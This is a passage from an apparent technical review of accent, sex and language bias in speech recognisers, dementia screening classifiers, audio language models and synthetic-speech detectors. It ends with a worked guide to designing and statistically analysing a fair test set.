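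Even a perfect transcript would preserve differences in what people said. The multilingual participants' transcripts were shorter, at 650 to 921 words per person. In the training data, people with dementia averaged 935 words and healthy people 1,209. A classifier that learned to associate short answers with dementia would flag many healthy L2 speakers. The Sheffield South Asian group had both the shortest transcripts and the most dementia labels. Transcript length is probably only part of the explanation, since Pahar and colleagues report that word counts did not differ significantly between the diagnostic groups.

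Vocabulary may also matter. When asked about school and the news, South Asian participants often mentioned Pakistan or Lahore, while healthy monolingual people mentioned British prime ministers. Someone who correctly remembers leaving a school in Lahore uses words that few healthy people in the training data used. The text classifiers did show a gap on these two questions, but the researchers analyzed which words were typical of each group, not which words led the classifier to its label.

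The acoustic classifier showed no significant gap on any of the 14 tasks, so background noise in the community centres is unlikely to be the main cause. It was also the least accurate, at 67% compared with 73% for the language models. Developers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

Pahar and colleagues partly attribute the many dementia labels in Sheffield to South Yorkshire accents. But the language models that produced those labels worked only from transcripts, so an accent could affect the labels only through transcription errors. The error rate for the Sheffield group is based on six people.

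The study cannot show how many cases the tool misses among multilingual people, because everyone in those communities who had a cognitive impairment spoke too little English to complete the questions. A developer could raise the threshold for multilingual people until only 13% of the healthy ones were flagged, but nobody would know how many people with dementia the tool then missed.

### Audio language models that judge the speaker

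An audio language model takes a recording and a written instruction, such as "assess this candidate", and writes an answer. It can do this without first transcribing the speech, so the speaker's accent can affect the judgement directly.

*Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study of interviews and tests in which models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers. Everyone read the same script, so the difference cannot come from what they said, but it could come from accent, pace, hesitation or recording quality. Pronunciation may be a legitimate part of the score in a test of spoken English, but it should matter much less when two job candidates give the same answer. English is Nigeria's official language, so a Nigerian accent is not a sign that someone speaks it badly.

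Human judges are also biased by accent. A review of 27 hiring studies with 4,576 participants in six countries, summarised by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, found a consistent preference for candidates with standard accents. A company that replaces its interviewers with a model may therefore swap one bias for another, and would need to measure both.

### Does accent bias recur on another corpus?

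In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested 12 audio language models on real recordings. To check whether their results held up, they used both a set of 406 L2 speakers from the Speech Accent Archive, with six first languages between them, and L2-ARCTIC, with 400 sentences from each speaker. The models had to suggest hobbies for the speaker, guess a luxury shopper's budget, write a story about an imaginary person, cast an actor, or review a job candidate. Another language model extracted attributes from each answer, such as a job or pay level, and a human checker agreed with 97% of the extractions.

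To measure bias, they compared how often each attribute value v occurred in each accent group g, P_g(v), with its average over all groups, P̄(v):

TVD = average over groups of ½ Σ_v |P_g(v) − P̄(v)|

score = 100 × TVD / (1 − 1/number of groups)

Suppose a model recommends entry-level pay for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and standard pay for everyone else. The average is 50% for each pay level, so each group is 10 points away from it on both. The TVD is 0.1 and the score is 20. A score of 0 means every group got the same mix of answers.

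| Task | Mean score, Speech Accent Archive | Mean score, L2-ARCTIC | Rank correlation between corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 12.3 | 8.3 | 0.91 |
| Profile a shopper | 11.7 | 6.3 | 0.76 |
| Write a story | 9.9 | 6.0 | 0.62 |
| Cast an actor | 8.3 | 4.6 | 0.36 |
| Review a job candidate | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.80 |

Averaged over the tasks, the rankings of the 12 models by accent bias on the two corpora had a correlation of 0.76. The last column gives the correlation for each task, calculated from the published scores. A model that is unusually sensitive to accent on one corpus is therefore likely to be so on the other, though less reliably for casting. The correlation does not show that the same accents fare badly on both corpora, because the score does not indicate which accents a model favours, and Lin, Hirota and colleagues did not compare the treatment of the four first languages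 that both corpora include.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because chance alone produces a score above zero. A model that gave random fifty-fifty verdicts to six groups of 68 speakers would typically score about 5. This is why several scores above 10 on the Speech Accent Archive were not significant. Lin, Hirota and colleagues tested significance by randomly reassigning whole speakers, not single clips, to accent groups 10,000 times.

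The job review by Lin, Hirota and colleagues seems to show that hiring is the safest use, but a low score can also mean that a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. Most models rated most candidates as average and recommended standard pay, perhaps because the "interview answer" on the Speech Accent Archive was a paragraph about a shopping list. Four models scored exactly zero there. The team also discarded any value that appeared fewer than ten times, so a model could rate nine Arabic speakers as novices and everyone else as average and still score zero.

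VIBE's accent groups contain no L1 speakers, so the benchmark cannot show whether models favor L1 speakers over L2 speakers. The University of Washington study compared American and British speakers with others, the comparison most likely to show a gap.

### Four ways of judging the same answers

*The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people with different accents get equally helpful answers to the same questions. The models did not score the speakers. The researchers cloned one male and one female voice for each of six accents and used them to speak 40 questions, with and without hesitations. Three audio language models each answered all 960 recordings. A Gemini model then judged the text of the answers in three ways without knowing the accents, and 18 people judged some of the answers.

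| Method | Judge | Amount judged | Result for Eastern European accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | Gemini | 2,880 answers | No significant differences between accents (p = 0.33) |
| Choose the more helpful of two answers | Gemini | 1,350 pairs | 142 wins, 192 losses, the rest ties (p = 0.007) |
| Choose the best and worst of six | Gemini | 238 sets | Not significantly different from US English (p > 0.37) |
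| Choose the best and worst of four | People | 420 sets | Significantly worse than US English (p < 0.001) |

For the last two methods, the researchers used a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each accent a positive number called its worth. The probability that an answer is the best in a set is its accent's worth divided by the sum of the worths in the set. If all six accents were equal, each worth would be 0.167. Gemini's choices gave worths from 0.151 to 0.184. The human choices gave 0.114 for Eastern European English and 0.249 for Indian English, which scored higher than US English.

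The pairwise test and the ranking model disagree partly because the pairwise test combined each accent's results against all five others, while the ranking model compared each accent with US English alone. Choosing the best and worst of six also leaves the order of the other four unknown. The 1–5 scores were even less sensitive, since many answers got a 3.

The pairwise p-value of 0.007 is also too low. Eastern European was the worst of six accents, and correcting for picking the worst one would raise the p-value to about 0.04. The 450 pairs with an Eastern European voice contain only 90 different answers, each compared with five others. One poor answer can lose five times, but the test treats these losses as independent. The pairs also came from scenarios that the researchers had selected partly because the 1–5 scores differed most there.

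The human result is stronger evidence that some answers were less helpful. But 18 people made all 420 judgements, so a few with unusual preferences could affect the result. More importantly, every method used answers to the same 12 voices, so the Eastern European result is based on only one man and one woman.

It's also unclear whether the models understood all the speakers equally well. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed Eastern European voices at least as accurately as any others. The third model, LFM2-Audio, had an error rate of 57% for these voices and 15% for Southern British ones, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. It also had the widest helpfulness gap, 0.59 points between those two accents.

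### What matched scripts can isolate

In a matched-script test, people with different accents say the same words, as in the University of Washington study and VIBE. The design deliberately removes differences in what people say, which seem to cause much of the problem in dementia screening. If all of CognoMemory's participants had read the same script about their schooldays, no classifier could have reacted to "Lahore" or to shorter answers. A classifier that is fair on a matched script may therefore still be unfair when people speak for themselves. Testing both would help separate the effect of how people sound from the effect of what they say.

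A single script is also a poor test of judgement, because a model that gives everyone the same score will look fair. Accent Bias in Britain's *Training for employers* reports a study of human recruiters that avoided this by having each accent give both better and worse answers. Legal recruiters judged the answers by their quality and were not swayed by accent. Testers could use the same design for audio language models. A fair and useful model would score the better answers higher by about the same amount in every accent.

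The effect of accent also depends on the task, and a question with one right answer leaves less room for accent to matter than a request to assess a candidate. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested a Voxtral model on the same multiple-choice questions spoken in American, British and Indian voices. The model's accuracy stayed between 78.75% and 80.5% across the voices, while reversing the order of the options lowered it by up to 5 points.

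### Real and synthetic voices

Real recordings contain real accents, but speakers also differ in voice, pace and microphone. Voice cloning lets a tester put any text into any voice, including hundreds of interview answers that would take too long to record, but the clones may not keep the accent.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues checked their clones with UTMOS, software that predicts how natural listeners would find a recording, and found no significant differences between accents. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) reports that UTMOS gives real Japanese speakers lower scores the less proficient they are in English. If UTMOS gives lower scores to foreign accents in real speech, similar scores for all the clones may mean that cloning weakened their accents. Whisper's word error rates were also nearly the same for all six accents (10.8–11.5%),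 which is unusual for real accented speech. If cloning did weaken the accents, the study may underestimate how differently the models would treat real speakers.

*It's not a representation of me* (2025) had people rate accented voices from two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Speechify. When listeners identified the accent correctly, they rated the African, Australian, British and Indian voices about as highly as the American ones. The standard errors were around 0.2 points on a rating that averaged a little over 4, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

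A third option is a voice changer, which can turn one recording into several accents. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of how subtitle errors affect viewers' opinions of a speaker, used ElevenLabs to give the same video an American or a Hindi speaker's voice. Both versions kept the original timing, so their pace and pauses did not differ. But rhythm is part of an accent, so this method reproduces only some of what listeners would hear in a real Hindi speaker. The study also used different settings for the two accents, which could itself affect a model's score.

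Synthetic voices are most useful for testing many scripts, with real speakers used to check the results. A tester could record a few dozen people reading a short script, clone their voices, and have the clones read the same script. If a model scores an accent much lower in the real recordings than in the clones, the cloning has probably removed part of the accent, and results from longer synthetic tests would be too favourable to the model.

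## Changing who speaks in the training data

The recognisers and detectors compared so far differ in design, size and training data, so researchers can't tell from their errors how much the choice of speakers matters. To find out, they have to train the same system several times and change only who speaks in the training data.

Such experiments bear on a disagreement about how to close accent gaps. Some hold that developers only need to keep adding data, because a larger and more varied collection will include more voices and accents. Others think developers must deliberately collect speech from the people their systems handle badly. Metzger and colleagues describe adding data as the standard approach. They found that gaps persisted from one generation of recognisers to the next, but those systems differed in much more than the amount of data. Increasing model size did not consistently reduce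 the gaps either. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that a larger version of the recogniser Qwen3 performed more evenly across accents than a smaller one, while the largest Whisper performed less evenly than smaller versions.

### More speakers or more minutes from each

In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers on speakers with one accent and tested them on accents missing from the training data.

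| Language | Training speakers | Test speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | American LibriVox readers | 6 L2 speakers, one for each first language in L2-ARCTIC |
| Spanish | Mexicans in Common Voice | 647 people with four accents from Spain |
| Mandarin | People from Anhui province | 43 people from seven other parts of China |

Every recogniser started from the same pretrained version of Meta's MMS. Yong and colleagues measured the character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts letters or Chinese characters.

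The first experiment fixed the total amount of speech and varied the number of speakers. For example, five hours can come from 5 people recording an hour each or 15 people recording 20 minutes each. The table gives the character error rates on the unfamiliar accents.

| Language and total speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
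| Spanish, 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin, 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Training on more speakers reduced errors in all three languages. Mandarin improved by far the most, but the recognisers in that comparison were too inaccurate to use. With more hours of training speech, adding speakers lowered the Mandarin error only from 23.1% to 21.3%.

The benefit of extra speakers also levels off, as Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) found in *More Speaking or More Speakers?*. They trained a recogniser on 10 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech and 108 hours without transcripts. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech's harder development set was 28.3% when the 10 hours came from 24 readers, 23.2% with 120 and 23.0% with 251. They did not test accents.

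Next, Yong and colleagues fixed the number of speakers and varied how long each one spoke. More speech from each person usually helped, but adding speakers could help more. In Mandarin, training on ten people who spoke for 10 minutes each produced a better recogniser than training on five who spoke for 30 minutes each, although the ten supplied a third less speech.

They also trained English recognisers on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American reader. As the hours increased, the error on American English kept falling, but the error on L2 speakers stayed at about 20%. In this extreme case, more data widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar accents. Their other experiments show that training on more speakers helps people with unfamiliar accents, but not whether the gap closes, because they don't include error rates on the training accent.

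### Adding accents

To test accent variety, Yong and colleagues kept the number of speakers and the minutes per speaker fixed. The English training data had 20 people who spoke for an hour each. At first all were American. The researchers then replaced individual Americans with speakers who had other accents, such as Irish and British, until the data had five accents. They did the same with 15 Spanish speakers and 15 Mandarin speakers.

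As Yong and colleagues added accents to the training data, the error on unfamiliar accents in English and Spanish fell at first and then rose again. In Mandarin it did not improve. They conclude that accent variety helps little when the number of speakers is fixed, and advise developers to recruit more speakers instead.

The experiment hardly changed the mix of accents, since at most 4 of the 20 English speakers were not American. Each added accent came from one person, whose voice and microphone may have mattered as much as the accent. The added accents were Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand, all L1 accents, while the test speakers were all L2 speakers. Training on an Irish reader may do little to help a recogniser with Vietnamese-accented English. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adding Vietnamese speakers.

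The training sets were also small, about 11 to 20 hours, and the model had been pretrained on many languages, which may have given it some of the variety the researchers were trying to add. The advice is most useful to someone building a first recogniser for a language with little data.

Maison and Estève (2023) reached a similar conclusion with more data in *Some voices are too common*. They trained a French recogniser on different selections of 50,000 Common Voice clips, each totalling about 71 hours. Raising the number of speakers from about 5,300 to 6,756 lowered the word error rate from 13.7% to 13.4%. Training on clips from only one group did not help that group more than training on a random sample, so they recommend maximising the number of speakers rather than demographic diversity.

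But their random sample had about 12 times as many speakers as the selections by accent. Comparing only selections with the same number of speakers gives a different result. "Native" here means speakers who described their accent as French from France.

| Training clips | Speakers | Error, native | Error, accented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native only | 432 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 6.7 points |
| Half native, half accented | 432 | 13.4% | 18.0% | 4.6 points |
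| Accented only | 432 | 14.0% | 17.6% | 3.6 points |
| Random sample | about 5,300 | 12.6% | 17.4% | 4.8 points |

When each training set had 432 speakers, including more accented speech lowered the error on accented speakers and narrowed the gap. The accented-only set contained repeated clips, so new recordings might have helped more. Training on that set worked almost as well for accented speakers as training on a random sample with 12 times as many people. Both the number of speakers and their accents therefore seem to matter, and a developer with few speakers has more reason to choose them carefully.

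### Finding speech with a particular accent

Targeted collection does not always require new recordings, because large datasets often contain accented speech that nobody has labelled. In *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2024), at Google, trained an accent classifier on Common Voice and used it to search about 350,000 hours of YouTube speech for accented clips. They then fine-tuned a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech on different YouTube samples with similar numbers of clips.

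| YouTube sample | Word error rate, Indian English |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| Random, without clips classified as Indian | 16.2% |
| Random | 15.2% |
| Clips grouped as Indian by a classifier that had not learned that accent | 14.4% |
| Clips classified as Indian by a classifier that had | 13.7% |

This supports both positions. Most of the improvement, 20.6 of 23.1 points, came from training on YouTube speech with the Indian clips removed. YouTube has more varied voices, microphones and topics than audiobooks, and the filter may have missed some Indian speakers. But the error on US English was 11.9% with the same sample, so a gap of about 4 points remained. Choosing Indian clips reduced this gap to about 2 points without noticeably raising the error on US English, because the training data also included some American speech.

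The fourth row of the table is the most useful for rare accents. The classifier had no Indian category, but its representations of Indian clips were similar enough for an algorithm to group them. A developer may therefore be able to find an accent that has no labelled training data.

When recordings of an accent are scarce, training on similar accents can help. In *AccentFold*, Owodunni, Yadavalli and colleagues (2024) used English speech in 120 African accents, 41 of which appeared only in the test data. For each of the 41, they trained a recogniser on 20 other accents. The average word error rate was 36.7% when they chose the 20 at random, 34.8% when they chose the geographically closest and 33.2% when they chose those that a neural network represented as most similar. Some of the benefit could come from larger training sets, because the amount of speech in each set of 20 varied. Yoruba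 had 15,407 clips, while many accents had fewer than 100. In a test on one accent, the choice of training accents mattered less as their number grew.

Training on the speech of one person may improve recognition of others with a similar accent. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes recognisers trained further on 500 synthetic clips that imitated one Indian speaker. The average word error rate for three other Indian speakers fell from 25.6% to 16.9%, and training on real accented recordings lowered it to 11.4%. Yong and colleagues trained recognisers on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American and found little improvement for L2 speakers. The starting models differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a speaker's accent can matter more than the number of hours.

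### Men and women in a detector's training data

*What You Train Is What You Get*, from July 2026, reports a similar experiment on synthetic speech detectors that varied speakers' sex instead of their accent. The researchers pooled the ASVspoof 5 clips for all 32 speech generators, split them again, and made nine training sets with different shares of men and women. They trained a separate detector for each generator and each mix.

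The table gives equal error rates for detectors that used WavLM, a pretrained encoder. The average gap is the mean of the absolute values of the 32 gaps, so it can differ from the difference between the two averages.

| Training clips | Women's error | Men's error | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 2.78% | 4.69% | 1.92 points |
| All women's, 25% of men's | 1.21% | 3.15% | 1.94 points |
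| All women's, 50% of men's | 1.13% | 2.17% | 1.04 points |
| All women's, 75% of men's | 1.14% | 1.57% | 0.44 points |
| All clips | 2.23% | 2.18% | 0.27 points |
| All men's, 75% of women's | 1.67% | 1.05% | 0.63 points |
| All men's, 50% of women's | 2.32% | 1.10% | 1.22 points |
| All men's, 25% of women's | 3.29% | 1.17% | 2.13 points |
| Men only | 5.06% | 2.78% | 2.28 points |

The sex with fewer training clips had the higher error for 31 of the 32 generators. Adding men's clips to a mostly female training set halved the error on men's speech and hardly changed the error on women's. This supports collecting more speech from underrepresented groups.

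The researchers also conclude that pooling all the clips is a better way to achieve balance than adding part of one group's clips. That is doubtful, because the detectors trained on all the clips made more errors on both sexes than those trained on all the women's clips and 75% of the men's. Extra data should not have raised both error rates, so the detectors probably differed in some other way.

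Speaker overlap is a bigger problem. The researchers did not separate speakers between the training and test data, and they expect people in the test data to appear in the training data too. A detector trained only on women was therefore probably trained on other clips of the women in its test, but not on any clips of the men. Some of the gap may come from training on those particular women rather than on women's voices in general.

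They found that balanced data nearly closed the gap for detectors that used spectrograms but left WavLM's bias "largely intact". On generators in the training data, the gap fell by similar amounts, 90% for spectrograms and 86% for WavLM. The difference was larger on generators that were not in the training data, where the WavLM gap fell only from 1.59 to 1.49 points, but those detectors had equal error rates above 30% and were barely usable. They retrained only the classifier that used WavLM's output, so they could not tell whether retraining WavLM itself would have removed more of the bias.

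Balanced training data does not guarantee that a detector performs equally well for each group. In *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*, Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) used the official training set of ASVspoof 5, which is balanced by sex. The detector AASIST still had an equal error rate of 24.9% for women and 21.4% for men. Giving some groups' clips more weight in training raised the rates to 27.8% for women and 23.9% for men.

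The effect of balance is less clear for recognisers, too. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, fine-tuned Whisper small on 11 mixes of men and women from LibriSpeech. They recommend 60–70% women, but the overall error was 9.1% with 60% women, 7.6% with 70% and 9.9% with 80%. These jumps between neighbouring mixes look more like chance than an effect of balance. Whisper had already learned from 680,000 hours of speech, so even a model fine-tuned only on men had learned from women's speech.

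### Adjusting thresholds after training

The July 2026 study also tested six ways of choosing thresholds after training. With one threshold for everybody, the false positive rates of men and women differed by 1.5 points on average. Separate thresholds chosen to equalise these rates cut the difference to 0.01 points.

This made the detectors miss more fakes. For detectors trained on all the women's clips and 25% of the men's, the share of fakes detected fell from 97.3% to 84.8% for men and from 98.7% to 92.4% for women, even though the women's false positive rate stayed at 1.2%. The old threshold would have kept the women's rate the same and caught more fakes, so better thresholds could probably have prevented some of the misses.

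The gap in equal error rate stayed at 1.317 points with all six methods, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the thresholds. They take this as evidence that thresholds cannot correct the underlying disparity, but none of the six methods could have changed the gap, because a group's equal error rate is always measured at the threshold where its false positive and false negative rates are equal.

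Thresholds affect how many real speakers a detector flags as fake. Fursule and colleagues reduced AASIST's difference in false positive rates between women and men from 7.8 to 3.6 percentage points by using a separate threshold for each group. Doing the same for accents would require knowing each caller's accent. The results also depend on the generator, and false positive rates rose above 70% when the July study applied thresholds to fakes from generators that were not in the training data.

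### Accent in detector training

Other experiments on detectors' training data have mostly varied the generators. In *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets*, Yi, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on 94 hours of speech with fakes from 53 generators and another on 1,982 hours with fakes from 10. On three other datasets, the first had an average equal error rate of 13.0% and the second 19.7%. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) also reports that more varied sources and generators help more than more hours of speech. These results support variety over volume, but they don't show whether a detector needs real speech in a particular accent. All the real speech in Yi and colleagues' smaller training set came from a single dataset.

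A version of Yong and colleagues' experiment could test this. A researcher could train three versions of a detector on real speech from 200 people, replacing none, a quarter or half of them with Indian speakers of English and keeping the fakes and the minutes per person the same. The researcher would then compare the false positive rates on new Indian speakers. Everyone would need to record in the same conditions to separate the effect of accent from that of equipment.

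## How to compose a test set

Suppose a British bank wants to screen phone calls with a detector of synthetic speech and needs to know how often it will flag real customers with different accents. No public corpus was made to answer that, so the bank has to compose a test set from existing recordings, new ones or both. Each decision limits the later ones, so the order matters:

1. Name the population the classifier will meet.
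2. Choose the accent groups and decide who assigns the labels.
3. Fix the number of speakers in each group.
4. Cap the number of clips per speaker.
5. Keep speakers, sentences and source corpora apart from the training data.
6. Match the groups on text, age, sex and recording conditions, or measure these and allow for them.
7. Fix one decision threshold for all groups.
8. Report the error for each accent and for the worst group, with intervals.

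### The population

The test set should represent everyone whose speech will reach the classifier, with recordings like those it will receive. The bank's customers speak spontaneously, mostly over mobile networks, and some call from the street. A random sample of past callers would be a good starting point, although it leaves out people who have stopped phoning.

It is better to recruit equal numbers of speakers from each accent group, and weight the results by each group's share of callers, than to match the population's mix of accents. If 5% of callers have an Indian accent, a random sample of 400 callers would contain only about 20 of them, too few for a useful error rate. If the false positive rates are 2%, 4% and 12% for three groups that make up 85%, 10% and 5% of callers, the bank should expect to flag 2.7% of real callers (0.85 × 2% + 0.10 × 4% + 0.05 × 12%). The simple mean of the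 three rates, 6%, would overstate this. The bank needs the 2.7% figure to plan its staffing and the 12% figure to decide whether to use the detector at all.

### Groups and labels

The bank should collect detailed labels, with separate questions about region, first language and accent. It should write down the rule for turning the answers into groups before it sees any results, because otherwise it could redraw the groups until a gap appears or disappears.

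Coarse accent labels can make error rates misleading. The Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset contains commands to smart speakers from about 1,000 people, and its dialect groups are six regions of the United States, "Latino" and "Asian" (*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, 2026). Herron and colleagues point out that "Asian" covers both South and East Asian speakers, so an error rate for this group may not be accurate for either. Merging groups can be reasonable for broad questions. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) combines the six US regions into one "Native" category to reduce imbalance. This suits a comparison of native speakers with others, but the average would hide a problem with Southern speech.

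Herron and colleagues also suggest an "other" group for accents with too few speakers. This keeps those people in the test and lets testers compare the group's error rate with the majority's. But that comparison can't show whether the detector handles any one accent well, so a tester who needs to know that will have to recruit more speakers.

### Why speakers count more than clips

If a detector flags one of Anna's clips, it is more likely to flag her next one, because her voice, accent and phone are the same. Statisticians express the resulting loss of precision as the design effect:

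design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of clips per speaker, and r is the correlation of errors within a speaker. If r is 0, each clip is as informative as one from a new person. If r is 1, the detector treats all of a person's clips alike, and only the first one counts. Dividing the total number of clips by the design effect gives the number of independent clips that would be equally informative. For a false positive rate p measured on n clips, the 95% interval is about

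p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × design effect / n)

Suppose a classifier has a measured false positive rate of 10% on 1,000 clips of real speech, and its errors on clips from the same speaker have a correlation r of 0.2. If 20 people recorded 50 clips each, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 clips give about as much information as 93 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. If 100 people recorded 10 clips each, the design effect is 2.8 and the interval is about ±3 points.

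| Speakers | Clips each | Total clips | Design effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 10.8 | 10% ± 6.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 10% ± 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% ± 1.9 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 100.8 | 10% ± 5.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 10% ± 5.9 |

A tester who ignores the correlation would report ±1.9 points for all three 1,000-clip designs. The designs in the last two rows are equally precise, although one has a hundred times as many clips. Collecting ten times as many clips from the same 20 people narrowed the interval only from 6.1 to 5.9 points.

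The right cap on clips per speaker depends on r. With r at 0.2, going from 10 to 50 clips per person narrows the interval by about 12%, which is hardly worth the effort. With r at 0.05, it narrows the interval by about 31%. The bank can estimate r from a pilot with a few dozen people who record several clips each. It would calculate each person's false positive rate, take the variance of those rates, subtract the variance that comes from having few clips per person, and divide the result by p(1 − p). With r at 0.2 and p at 10%, personal rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so most people would rarely be flagged and a few would be flagged on a large share of their calls.

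### The effective number of speakers

People rarely contribute equally, and a speaker count hides this. The effective number of speakers corrects for it:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … )

Each s is one person's share of the clips. If 20 people each recorded 5% of the clips, the sum is 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, and its inverse, the effective number, is 20. If one of them instead recorded 525 of the 1,000 clips and the other 19 recorded 25 each, the effective number falls to 3.5. Dividing 1,000 clips by 3.5 gives about 288, which replaces m in the design effect. The interval around 10% grows to roughly ±14 points.

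In the German part of the Spoken Wikipedia, one name accounts for up to 60 of the 386 hours. If a single person recorded all 60, the effective number of speakers would be at most about 40, far below the 350 identified. Capping the number of clips per speaker restores the balance, and so does averaging over speakers, as Herron and colleagues recommend.

A thousand synthetic clips of an accent may add few new voices to a group that is short of speakers, and the accent may be wrong. Lin, Dong and colleagues measured how varied synthetic voices are with the Vendi score, which is related to the effective number but is calculated from the similarity of the voices instead of from speaker codes. They checked it on sets of 240 LibriSpeech clips with between 6 and 240 speakers. With eight of the 11 voice-comparison models they tried, sets with more speakers scored clearly higher. With the other three,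 the score was below 4 even for 240 speakers, so the choice of model matters. According to the eight usable models, all seven text-to-speech systems produced a narrower range of voices than real recordings of the same texts. Qwen3-TTS scored 28.1 when asked for male voices and only 16.6 when asked for female ones.

### How many speakers per group

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers n that each of two groups needs for a test to detect a difference δ in their average error:

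n > 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The z values depend on how often the tester accepts a false alarm and how often the test should find a real difference. With the usual 5% and 80%, z₁ and z₂ are 1.96 and 0.84 for a test that looks for a difference in either direction. Herron and colleagues take σ as 15 points and δ as 10 points of word error rate, and arrive at about 35 speakers per group.

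Detecting a smaller gap of 5 points requires four times as many speakers, about 140 per group. For a detector, σ also depends on the false positive rates. With 10 clips per speaker and r at 0.2, distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 55 speakers per group, and distinguishing 10% from 15% takes about 190.

Low error rates also take large groups to confirm. If the detector flags nobody in a group of 100 people who recorded one clip each, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, because a detector with that rate would produce no false alarms in 100 clips about 5% of the time (0.97^100). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the bank would need about 300 people with no false alarms.

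These numbers limit how many groups a tester can compare. With 600 speakers, the bank could test six accents with 100 people each, or 30 accents with 20 each, but the second design would detect only the largest gaps. Splitting every accent by sex and age leaves even fewer people in each group. According to Herron and colleagues, narrow groups describe people better but broad ones give more reliable results, and no analysis fully resolves this conflict.

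### Separation from the training data

The test set must share no speakers, sentences or source corpora with the training data. Many deepfake datasets reuse the same corpora, so the bank would have to trace each dataset back to the original recordings. If a developer does not disclose the training data, only recordings made after the system's release are safe.

The bank also needs to set aside part of the test set for choosing the threshold. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026), a study of speech encoders, divides its data by speaker into three parts. About half trains a detector, a quarter is for choosing features or the operating point, and a quarter is for the reported results. For a detector that is already trained, the bank needs only the last two parts. If it chose the threshold on the same callers it used to measure the false positive rate, the threshold would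 fit those callers' quirks, and the reported rate would probably be too low.

### Matching, measuring and one threshold

*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) simulated comparisons between groups that differ in something other than the trait under test. Both groups had the same true error rate, but a nuisance factor, such as a noisy room, raised errors by about 11% in the clips it affected. When it affected 90% of the clips in one group and 10% in the other, a standard comparison found a statistically significant gap between the groups in 83.3% of simulations, rather than the expected 5% or so. When it affected 60% and 40% of the clips, the comparison still found a significant gap in 12.1% of simulations.

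The cleanest remedy is to match the groups by having everyone read the same text on the same type of phone and recruiting equal numbers of men and women of each age. If the bank uses existing recordings, matching means discarding clips that have no counterpart in the other group, which Liu and colleagues consider a waste of information. The alternative is to note each factor and adjust for it statistically. When they did this in the simulation, the share of false findings stayed near 5% throughout.

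Herron and colleagues propose a way to detect unrecorded differences between groups of speakers. Voices change little in middle age, so recognisers should make about as many errors for people of 35 as for people of 50. In Fair-speech, a corpus of voice commands from 593 people, speakers aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group, which suggested that they differed in something besides age. When the researchers compared only groups that were alike in everything else, the effects of age and sex disappeared, but the gap between Black and white speakers remained. The bank could run the same check on its own callers, although it would only catch imbalances related to age.

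How closely to match the groups depends on the question, because real callers also differ in what they say and where they call from. Herron and colleagues dropped Fair-speech recordings in which the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the noise, which helps to isolate accent. But if one group calls from noisy places more often, this rule removes some of the callers the bank is most likely to flag. The bank could test with and without the noisy recordings, and the difference in results would suggest how much of a gap between groups comes from noise.

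Accent groups should be compared within a single corpus. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested on several English corpora but compared groups only within each one, because differences between corpora may affect errors more than the speakers' traits do. A test set should therefore not take its British speakers from one corpus and its Indian speakers from another.

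As the last step before the test, the bank should set a single decision threshold for all callers. For example, it can choose the threshold that flags 1% of the callers reserved for this purpose, with accents weighted as they occur among customers. Saving every clip's score makes it easy to recalculate all the group rates if the bank changes the threshold later.

### Intervals that count people

For an interval, the usual method is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test with new data by resampling the data at hand. To respect the correlation between a person's clips, a tester resamples whole speakers:

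1. From the 100 speakers in a group, draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the group's error rate from all the clips of the speakers drawn.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

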